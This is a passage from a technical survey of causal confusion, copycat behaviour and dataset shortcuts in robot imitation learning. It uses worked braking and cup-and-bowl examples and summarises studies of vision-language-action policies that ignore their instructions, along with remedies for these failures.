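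An engineer could break the last assumption by making the model always predict a successful stop. The model would then brake hard half the time and gently the other half, because each action accompanied half of the recorded successes. The car would stop before the crossing in 62.5% of events, which is better than the drivers managed. To do better still, the engineer has to enter each action in turn and compare the predicted results. Under the same trained probabilities, hard braking always succeeds and gentle braking succeeds a quarter of the time, so the comparison favours hard braking. This works on dry roads because the drivers tried both actions there, but the answer is right only if nothing hidden influenced both their choice and the outcome. The drivers never braked hard on ice, so no predicted future would lead the model to do so, and if the engineer entered hard braking by hand, the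 result would be an extrapolation.

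## Observed cues mistaken for the causes of the demonstrator's actions

A learner that copies drivers has to work out which of the things it observes made them brake. *Causal confusion* is a policy's reliance on an observation that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. It comes from the additional variables the learner observes, so it can arise even when the learner observes everything the demonstrator used.

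### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two learners are trained to drive from the same images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One learner is trained on the whole image, and the other on the image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

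Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 steps. The driver meets ten pedestrians, brakes for 20 steps in a row for each one, and never brakes otherwise. The brake indicator light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier.

| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Steps | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | 10 | Brakes |
| Yes | On | 190 | Brakes |
| No | On | 10 | Doesn't brake |
| No | Off | 790 | Doesn't brake |

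A learner that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 980 of the 1,000 steps. One that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges 5% of the images matches the driver in only 950, so it appears worse.

On the road, the light depends on the copier's own braking. The copier that follows the light starts with it off and never brakes, so the light stays off and the copier drives at all ten pedestrians without slowing down. The copier with imperfect eyesight brakes in about 95% of the steps that require it. A real network would probably use both cues, and the more weight it gave to the light, the less reliably it would start to brake.

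### Why acting in sequence creates such cues

A driver's action changes what the driver observes a moment later, whereas labelling one animal photograph "cat" has no effect on the next photograph. Braking, for example, turns on the brake light, slows the car and tilts the bonnet, and the learner receives all these effects as inputs.

These cues predict the next action well because braking usually follows braking, as in the yellow light example. If a driver's action changes in a fraction $q$ of steps, repeating the previous action is correct in a fraction $1-q$. Recording more often lowers $q$ and makes repetition more accurate. If the steps were one-fifth as long, the drive above would have 5,000 steps but still only 20 changes, and following the light would be 99.6% accurate.

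In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the name *copycat problem* for a policy learning to repeat the demonstrator's previous action. In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the last action matches the recording at every step except the one where the driver moves off. In use, it would wait at the light forever.

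They expected the problem wherever a demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from its observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough to meet the second condition, even without a dashboard light, because the difference between them shows what the driver just did.

To test this, they trained copiers on pairs of successive observations in six simulated control tasks. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the copier's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.018 for the copier and 0.693 for the expert. Across tasks, the more predictable the copier was relative to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some copiers trained on a running robot never started to move.

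*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closely related failure, the *inertia problem*, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Most recorded steps at zero speed come from waiting in traffic, where the next action is to keep waiting. Speed is harder to deal with than a dashboard light because drivers do take it into account, so hiding it would remove information the policy needs to decide how hard to brake.

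### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the copier also received the expert's previous action, as a number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the symbol was left off the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

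All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies trained without the extra cue earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those trained with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy trained with the cue predicted held-out actions more accurately than the one trained without it, but played worse.

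A real windscreen doesn't show the driver's last action, so de Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from a 2019 driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others. The learners were trained to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with or without a record of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With position history | Without position history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
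| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The history improved the predictions but cut the distance driven by 46%. The spreads for interventions and collisions overlap a good deal, so those two rows are weaker evidence. The experiment also didn't isolate what in the history made the driving worse. Still, the car's past positions are a reasonable input for a driving policy, and they reveal the car's previous actions.

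### Why held-out demonstrations don't help

Held-out recordings can't reveal that a network has mistaken the brake light for a cause of braking, just as they can't reveal covariate shift, because a human driver produced them too. The brake light therefore predicts braking just as well in them. They do expose a network that has memorised its examples, because the memorised details are missing from the new recordings.

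Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give a linear version of the argument. Let each row of a matrix $Z$ hold the inputs at one recorded step, and let $W^*$ be the weights the demonstrator really used, so the recorded actions are $ZW^*$. If some inputs are redundant, there is a nonzero $V$ with $ZV = 0$, and then

$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^*$$

The wrong weights $W^* + V$ exactly reproduce every recorded action, as well as those in any held-out recording with the same redundancy. They produce wrong actions only when the redundancy no longer holds and $Z_{\text{new}}V \neq 0$.

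Suppose a cup stands 10 centimetres to the right of a bowl in every recording. Reaching for the cup is then the same movement as reaching 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl. If someone moves only the bowl 20 centimetres to the left, a policy that reaches relative to the bowl misses the cup by 20 centimetres, and a policy that averages the two rules misses by 10.

The brake light is a slightly easier case, because in 20 of the 1,000 steps it is on without a pedestrian or off with one. An engineer who suspected a copycat could score only the steps at which the driver's action changed. The copier that follows the light would get all 20 wrong. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that gives such steps more weight in training. Neither the scoring nor the extra weight helps with the cup and the bowl, because they always move together.

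### Testing candidate causes one set at a time

Setting the light from outside would settle the question. If an engineer switches it on at random moments, the driver carries on braking for pedestrians and ignoring the light. This is an *intervention*, and causal inference writes the result as $p(a \mid \text{do}(x))$, the probability of action $a$ when someone sets the observation to $x$. Nobody can reach into a camera image and change one variable so easily, so de Haan and colleagues intervened indirectly:

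1. Split each observation into separate factors. For the Atari games, an encoder compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Treat every subset of the factors as a candidate set of causes. With $n$ factors there are $2^n$ subsets, which is about a billion for $n = 30$.
3. Train a single network to act as the policy for any subset. For each training example, pick a subset at random, set all the other factors to zero, and tell the network which ones remain.
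4. Test some of the subsets, either by running their policies and recording the total reward or by asking an expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most.
5. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each factor helps or hurts. When using trial runs, fit it again after each run and try promising subsets more often. At the end, keep the best subset.

Suppose that trial drives earn 10 points when the policy uses only pedestrians as a cue, 2 when it uses both pedestrians and the light, and 0 when it uses only the light or neither. On average, using pedestrians raises the score from 0 to 6, and using the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The regression therefore selects the policy that uses only pedestrians.

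With trial runs, the method identified the true causes on MountainCar and the hopping robot, and after tens of episodes it approached the performance of policies without the added cue. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that used the same encoder without the added symbol. Expert queries also worked on the first two tasks, and the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger, which took hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. Expert queries didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for earning reward.

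The method depends heavily on the first step. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained part of all three, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. No choice of subset can remove the light if every factor contains part of it. The trial runs are also a problem because some candidate policies will ignore pedestrians.

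### Getting the causes from other information

Later methods try to avoid both trial runs and repeated questions to the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that an engineer can often choose how a demonstration starts. If the engineer varies the starting state at random, the starting positions of pedestrians will be related both to how the road looks and to what the expert soon does. The brake light at the first step will be unrelated to any starting variable, because there has been no earlier action for it to reflect. The method keeps an observed feature only if some starting variable is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions, and it masks all other features.

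They prove that, with unlimited recordings and under several assumptions, the method never masks a feature the expert uses. It can still leave a misleading feature unmasked. The method also needs features that separate cleanly, and they attribute the weaker result on one of their two tasks to imperfect separation.

Another option is to record where the demonstrator looks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, they penalised the network when its strongest activity fell on different parts of the image from the person's gaze. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker. The method assumes that people look at what matters to their decision, although the researchers accept that people sometimes get distracted.

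The Atari results include versions of the games with the previous action drawn on the screen. This symbol lowered the scores of plain copying in all 15 games, and training with gaze data recovered some of the loss. But in 11 games, the gaze-trained copier with the symbol still scored lower than a plain copier without it, so covering up a known distraction usually worked better than recording gaze. Gaze training also isn't designed for the copycat problem, because gaze data shows where someone looked, not whether the learner is repeating an old action.

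In Dai and colleagues' method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects before a demonstration and names them aloud while demonstrating. Software blanks out the rest of each image, and the policy learns from what remains. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. Placing markers took time, so they gave about nine demonstrations each instead of eleven, but the robot did much better. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, with three trained policies for each method, and eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before.

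If the data already contains a misleading cue, an engineer can also change which demonstrations the policy trains on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a robot that had to pull a book out sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the recordings, white backgrounds coincided with sideways pulls, so the robot often pulled sideways in front of a white background and brought the upper book down. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the sideways demonstrations with white backgrounds, and the researchers rebalanced the dataset. Another method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but didn't cause the failures.

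| Method | What it needs besides ordinary recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs (de Haan and colleagues) | A score for each run, and separable features | Approached policies without the added cue on two control tasks |
| Masking from starting states (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Control of starting states, measurements of the true state, and separable features | Approached manual masking on a pole-balancing task, with a larger gap on a reaching task |
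| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Eye tracking during demonstrations | Scores 27.1% above plain copying on average in Atari with the added cue, and just over 8% above it in driving |
| Markers and speech (Dai and colleagues) | A teacher who knows and can point out what matters | Success above 77%, compared with about 40% for plain copying |
| Rebalancing (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026)) | Failures to trace, and some recordings without the misleading pattern | Success of 84%, compared with 44% before |

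The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The second column is more useful for choosing one. A carmaker with a good simulator can use trial runs, while a laboratory with a patient teacher and a table of objects may prefer markers.

### Longer memories in newer robot policies

For years, robotics researchers avoided the copycat problem by giving policies almost no memory. Such policies can't do tasks that require remembering earlier steps, such as adding exactly two spoonfuls of sugar. Recent experiments with diffusion policies suggest that the problem does occur, but less widely than the early results implied.

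In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that the diffusion policies they studied often had the opposite problem and made too little use of past actions. Training the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones improved performance.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of memory and data. On two tasks that need little memory, pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square nut on a peg, longer histories lowered performance when demonstrations were scarce. This drop shrank as they added data, and it also depended on the network's design, with one common design failing badly where another still worked. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop. On two tasks that did require memory,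 policies with long histories failed mostly because of clumsy handling, and those that managed the physical movements usually also remembered where to return the object. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested rigorously how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

Sobol Mark and colleagues found clearer signs of misleading cues. Their simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed every time, so it had to remember how many it had already pressed. To help it, they also trained the network to report that number. The reports became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own attempts, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

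This is surprising, because the number of presses is the information the policy needs. But a network can infer the right count from the wrong evidence. If experts press buttons at a steady pace, for example, it can infer the count from elapsed time, but that count will be wrong once the robot fumbles a button. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-perfect demonstrations include very few histories with fumbles and corrections.

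Training the policy to predict longer sequences of actions reduced the problem. When the researchers moved from expert recordings to the robot's own attempts, the error in reading the count from the policy's features rose 7.2-fold with sequences of 10 actions and 2.9-fold with sequences of 50. This would be expected if copying is part of the problem, because the last action is little help in predicting the action fifty steps later. The researchers' own method replaces the full history with a few important frames, such as those showing a button press, so that the policy receives similar input from hesitant and smooth attempts. Its success rate on real robots was 70% higher than that of the best alternative, although someone has to define the important events for each task.

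### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion is the wrong diagnosis. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner observes every variable, including the previous action. Nothing hidden influences both the observation and the expert's choice, so

$$p(a \mid \text{do}(s)) = p(a \mid s)$$

and ordinary copying estimates the right quantity. With a capable enough network and unlimited recordings of every combination of inputs, it would recover the expert's policy. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a network, and the copier's own actions then compound its errors, as they do near the verge.

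The table of 1,000 steps supports them. All four combinations of pedestrian and light occur in it, and a copier that fits all four rows perfectly will brake for pedestrians regardless of the light. The newer results on memory also fit, since more data reduced the harm, as does the fact that some copiers with the added cue caught up after many more demonstrations.

The case for a causal account rests on what happens with limited data. The relation between the expert's action and its true causes still holds when the learner takes over, but a relation between the action and something that merely accompanies it may not. This gives engineers a reason to find the misleading input and remove it, which took far fewer expert queries than DAgger on two tasks. Treating the problem purely as covariate shift suggests a different fix, such as giving rare steps more weight. This fix keeps the previous action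 available as an input, which Spencer and colleagues consider often essential for smooth control.

We can tell the two accounts apart by changing the braking example so that the driver can see the pedestrians but the camera can't. The driver brakes in 190 of the 200 steps with the light on, so the best prediction from the recordings is a 95% chance of braking when the light is on. If an engineer switched the light on at random, the driver would brake in only 20% of those steps, the same share as in the whole drive. The two probabilities now differ, and they would still differ with unlimited recordings.

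A perfect copier would start braking in 1.25% of the steps with the light off and continue braking in 95% of the steps with it on. It would brake 20% of the time, just like the driver, but at moments unrelated to pedestrians. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause of this kind would harm a copier even with unlimited data. They found no such cause in the original experiments, and their description seems to fit those experiments better.

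Neither name describes the intermediate case very well. The learner can see both the cup and the bowl, so nothing is hidden, but the two always move together. The recordings therefore lack the combinations that unlimited data was supposed to supply. More demonstrations in the same kitchen won't help, whichever account is right.

### A shortcut that more data can't remove

Guo and colleagues describe a version in which the misleading input is part of the answer. They start with a large robot policy that they leave unchanged, the base model, and add a small network that corrects its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. The small network learns from the difference between what the operator did, $a_h$, and what the base model had proposed, $a_b$:

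$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

It seems natural to show the small network the proposal it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this turns the task back into plain behaviour cloning. For any correction $\Delta$, define the complete policy $f = a_b + \Delta$. Then

$$\Delta - \Delta^* = f - a_h$$

so the correction has exactly the same error as a policy that tries to predict the operator's action from scratch. If the small network can represent any function of its inputs, the two problems have the same solutions on every dataset, whatever its size.

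Suppose the operator moves a plug 2 millimetres to the right. If the base model proposed 5 millimetres, the correct label is −3, and if it proposed 1 millimetre, the label is +1. The small network can produce both labels by subtracting the base model's proposal from 2. But it then has to work out the 2 millimetres from the camera images without any help from the much larger base model.

A capable network trained on plenty of corrections could copy the operator very well, and the theorem does not rule this out. The damage comes from training a small network to learn the whole action from a handful of takeovers, in exactly the situations where the base model failed.

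One remedy is to withhold the proposed action from the small network and give it only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task that involved placing a soft pad, where success meant touching the right area in time, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the small network raised the success rate to 95.0% when the network didn't receive the proposed action and lowered it to 40.0% when it did. The pad's average overlap with the target area rose in both cases, from 39.3% to 80.4% without the proposed action and to 50.9% with it.

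Withholding the action probably works by making the shortcut difficult, not impossible. The base model computes its proposal largely from the same camera images that the small network receives, so a large enough network could learn to reconstruct the proposal and cancel it again.

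## Accidental correlations from the way a dataset was assembled

Pooling several collections of demonstrations can create a misleading cue that none of them contains. Suppose laboratory A films people putting cups on a shelf, with its camera to the left of the table, and laboratory B films people opening drawers, with its camera to the right. The viewpoint never changes within either collection, so it can't predict anything there, but it predicts the task perfectly in the pooled data. A policy trained on both collections can therefore choose between the shelf and the drawer from the camera angle alone. A robot whose camera is on the left may then reach for a cup when asked to open a drawer.

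### How much the viewpoint reveals

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out how strong such a correlation is. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ for something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Their mutual information $I(u;v)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one narrows down the other. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised value:

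$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

This is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Now take two equally large collections that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, and suppose that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Then

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where the subscripts denote the collections. The formula follows in two steps. The viewpoint reveals which collection a recording came from and nothing else about the task, so $I(u;v)$ is exactly one bit. The entropy of $u$ is that same bit plus the average entropy of $u$ within the collections, and likewise for $v$, so $H(u)+H(v) = 2 + C/2$.

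The table assumes that each laboratory records all its own combinations equally often.

| What each laboratory records | $C$ | $\bar I$ | What the viewpoint leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one viewpoint | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Two tasks, two viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 | Which of two tasks |
| Eight tasks, eight viewpoints | 12 | 0.25 | Which of eight tasks |

With more variety inside each laboratory, a policy needs information besides the viewpoint to choose among the remaining tasks. But $I(u;v)$ is one bit in every row, so the viewpoint still rules out all of the other laboratory's tasks. Removing that bit requires overlap between the collections, and a small overlap has little effect. If each laboratory in the first row also filmed the other's task in 1% of its recordings, $\bar I$ would fall only from 1 to 0.92.

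### A large dataset in pieces

Open X-Embodiment is a public dataset of more than a million robot recordings, pooled from many separately collected parts. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of those parts. The images in each were far less varied than those in ordinary image datasets, and images from different parts formed separate clusters with little overlap. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one part.

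Policies trained on this data behave much as the two-laboratory example suggests. Xing and colleagues told three of them, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the dataset.

Accidental correlations can also arise within a single collection. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, people moving about changed the background over time, and the tasks changed over time too, so the background came to indicate the task. In another part, a few distinct lighting conditions also produced separate clusters of images, but the lighting was unrelated to the tasks. Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence of a correlation with the task.

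A policy may rely on the image and neglect the instruction, even though the instruction also identifies the task. Xing and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks learn large, simple differences first. Images from different parts of the dataset differ greatly, while the instructions are fairly similar because most ask the robot to pick up, put down, open or close something. The mathematical support they give for this explanation covers only linear models.

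### Breaking the link between camera and task

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. They trained three policies on two groups of demonstrations that differed in their range of viewpoints and their object positions, then tested the policies with the viewpoints swapped. Every policy failed completely at first, but each had some success after training with a wider range of viewpoints in each group, or with the two ranges closer together. Adding object positions helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that used only images. The policies stopped going to the wrong place before they began to succeed, so the success rate alone would not have shown this early progress.

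They also fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, to do two tasks with a real arm. In the training data, each task had its own camera position. They then tested the robot on combinations of task and camera position missing from that data, and people scored how strongly it tended to do the wrong task.

| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task | Success rate |
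|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The recordings of the third object contain neither of the missing combinations, but they help because the viewpoint no longer determines the task. If they made up half of each collection, $\bar I$ would fall from 1 to 0.4. They also enlarged the dataset, which may explain some of the gain. Dataset size is a less plausible explanation for the synthetic images, because software made them by redrawing each frame of the existing demonstrations from the other camera's viewpoint.

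Editing images takes less work than recording new demonstrations, but the recorded action must still be correct for the edited image. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to images from a robot's wrist camera. On 50 pick-and-place layouts, this raised the success rate from 42% to 52% when the objects were placed away from the gripper's path. When they could appear anywhere, including in the gripper's path, the success rate was 40%. Some of those edited images showed the arm moving straight through an obstacle, which the robot should not learn to do.

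### When the scene gives away the instruction

A single laboratory with one camera can run into a similar problem. An operator sets up a cabinet, records "open the cabinet" a hundred times, clears the table and sets up the next task. The scene then predicts the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as a bound:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

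The instruction $\ell$ can add at most $H(\ell \mid v)$ bits to a prediction of the action $a$, where $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the policy has the image $v$. The same kind of limit applied to a dynamics model's action input. If every recording of the cabinet carries the same instruction, the bound is zero. If 5% of them carry a second instruction, it is 0.29 bits, and if the two are equally common, it is one bit.

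Lian and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO without instructions and compared it with one that had them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took policies already trained with instructions, including π0.5, a successor to π0, and removed the instructions only when the robot was acting. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| LIBERO task group | Trained with instructions | Trained without | π0.5 with instructions | π0.5, instructions removed |
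|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

Each scene in the first three groups has one task, but the Goal group uses the same scene for several tasks, so a policy without instructions cannot determine which one to perform.

The third column shows that most LIBERO tasks can be completed without understanding the instructions, but not that a policy with access to instructions ignores them. The last column is better evidence for that, because π0.5 had the chance to learn to depend on its instructions, yet it completed about half the tasks without them. Policies varied a good deal in how much they relied on the scene. With the instructions removed, OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of all the tasks and π0 only 18.5%.

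### New instructions in familiar scenes

A more demanding test keeps the scene and asks for something else. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. The result depended on which part of the instruction changed:

- a different object to pick up: 29.3%;
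- a different place to put it: 0%, in 260 attempts;
- a different one of two identical bowls: 11.0%;
- opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl: 31.7%.

A robot can fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to language, for example because it never learned to grip a small dish. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded which object the robot touched and whether it carried out the scene's original task instead. Across 50 new tasks, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

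They then removed the object that the old task involved and repeated 15 of the new instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The improvement may not come entirely from preventing the robot from going for the old object, because with one fewer object on the table, it is also more likely to reach the right one by luck.

Policies differ in how much they depend on their instructions. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on 28 simulated tasks and then corrupted the instructions. ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, succeeded about as often when they reworded the instruction, deleted it, or replaced it with random words or another task's instruction. ACT probably ignores the instruction altogether, which did not hurt its performance on this benchmark. π0.5 had a success rate of only 12.6% on two-armed tasks before the instructions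 were changed. Substituting another task's instruction cut its success at the original task by 87.8%, but merely rewording the instruction cut it by 63.6%, so π0.5 was sensitive to the words without reliably responding to their meaning.

### Making the instruction count

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method compares two predictions of the action, one from the image alone and one from the image and the instruction, and rewards a large ratio of the second to the first. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of that ratio equals

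$$\log \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

This quantity is large when the action helps to identify an instruction that the image leaves uncertain. On four simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%, though 2.3 points of that gain came from a change in the network's design. Each task had its own scene, so these tasks didn't directly test whether the robot followed instructions. Lian and colleagues tested this more directly with a real arm. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in a single scene, and the robot then picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy.

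The method gives no reward when the image completely determines the instruction, because both probabilities are then 1 whatever the policy does, and the logarithm is zero. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes that allow several tasks, and present their objective as a way to make better use of existing data.

Fang and colleagues left the trained policy alone and adjusted its output. At each decision they compute an action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

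$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the policy would move the hand 10 centimetres to the right without an instruction and 6 with one. Setting $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, multiplies that 4-centimetre difference by 1.5, so the hand moves only 4 centimetres. If the instruction doesn't change the policy's output, the difference is zero and $\omega$ has no effect.

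When a separately trained policy supplied the action without an instruction, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of trials in which it completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The fall is almost three times the gain, so the adjustment often stopped the robot from completing the old task without getting it to complete the new one.

Adding a few demonstrations helped more than adjusting the output. In a real-robot experiment, Fang and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and varied the number for its alternatives. Across four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. With the adjusted output as well, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30 trials, respectively.

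Hou and Zhao tried the same remedy with more tasks. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of their new tasks and tested it on those tasks.

| Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new | 26.2% | 27.5% |

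We can learn little about language from the 90% score, because a policy that does only one task doesn't need to read the instruction. The results in the other rows are discouraging, particularly since the policy had trained on every task in its test. Across all 59 new tasks, including those with no training data, the two policies that also trained on the original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, about the same as π0.5 had before.

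Hou and Zhao conclude that current models have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions, but they may also have trained the models too little. Every run with more than one task had 200,000 steps of eight examples, so adding tasks meant fewer training examples for each, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. The percentages in the rows with several new tasks come from only 50 to 80 trials.

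### Why eight times the data left the shortcut in place

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on pick-and-place datasets of the same kind but different sizes, from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations. Success rose from 30% to 48% as the dataset grew. But the robot still reached for a distracting object near its wrist camera in 66% of trials designed to provoke this, down from 74%. After closing its gripper on nothing, it lifted anyway in 80% of trials, down from 86%.

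They also scored the policies on pairs of inputs, without running the robot. Some edits to an input should leave the action alone, such as an object placed off to one side. Others should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different object. If $R$ is the size of the unwanted response and $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes, the score is

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

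A policy that ignores the input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. Using eight times as many demonstrations raised the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25. Across 36 trained policies, this score tracked failures in the provoking trials much better than ordinary success did (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.31, respectively).

The two failures have different causes. In successful demonstrations, the object filling the wrist camera's view is nearly always the one the instruction names, so the view and the instruction agree. Adding a distractor to the picture separates these two cues. The lift after closing the gripper arises because the demonstrators never did anything else at that point. Editing pictures or improving captions cannot supply the missing alternative, so Liu and colleagues had to add recordings of random and failed movements, each labelled with what it actually showed.

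These changes and more detailed instructions raised success from 42% to 84% with the same number of task demonstrations. The robot reached for the distractor in 20% of trials and lifted an empty gripper in 24%. It still hadn't learned to recover from a failed grasp unless a recording showed how.

### More viewpoints, each tied to a task

Xing and colleagues found a case where adding variety to a dataset did harm. They started with ten simulated tasks in two groups, each group with its own viewpoint, and then gave every task its own viewpoint. Success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, although the tests used the same object positions and viewpoints as before. The first two rows below describe these designs, and the third is a hypothetical alternative. The last column gives $\bar I$ for each, computed from its definition.

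| How the ten tasks are filmed | Viewpoints | Combinations recorded | $\bar I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each of two viewpoints | 2 | 10 of 20 | 0.46 |
| Each from its own viewpoint | 10 | 10 of 100 | 1 |
| All from both viewpoints | 2 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

The second row has five times as many viewpoints as the first, but it covers only a tenth of the possible combinations instead of half, and a learner can always identify the task from the viewpoint alone. The last row has no more viewpoints than the first, but the viewpoint gives no information about the task.

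Filming every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten tasks, ten viewpoints and ten backgrounds make a thousand combinations. A laboratory can instead choose the viewpoint at random for each recording, which on average removes the correlation between viewpoint and task. It can also keep the camera in the same position for all tasks. The policy then can't infer the task from the viewpoint, but it learns nothing about other viewpoints. Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the less important factors and varying the rest, and note that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, a family of robot models from Google DeepMind, did much the same.

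### When varied movements help

Varying the demonstrators' movements is riskier than varying the background, because the policy has to produce the movements. If half the demonstrations approach a cube from the left and half from the right, a policy may start one way and finish the other, or average the two into a path that no demonstrator used.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested how much variety is useful. They measured the variety of the robot hand's paths through free space, after removing differences in the target's position, its orientation and the length of the reach. Their measure is

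$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j$$

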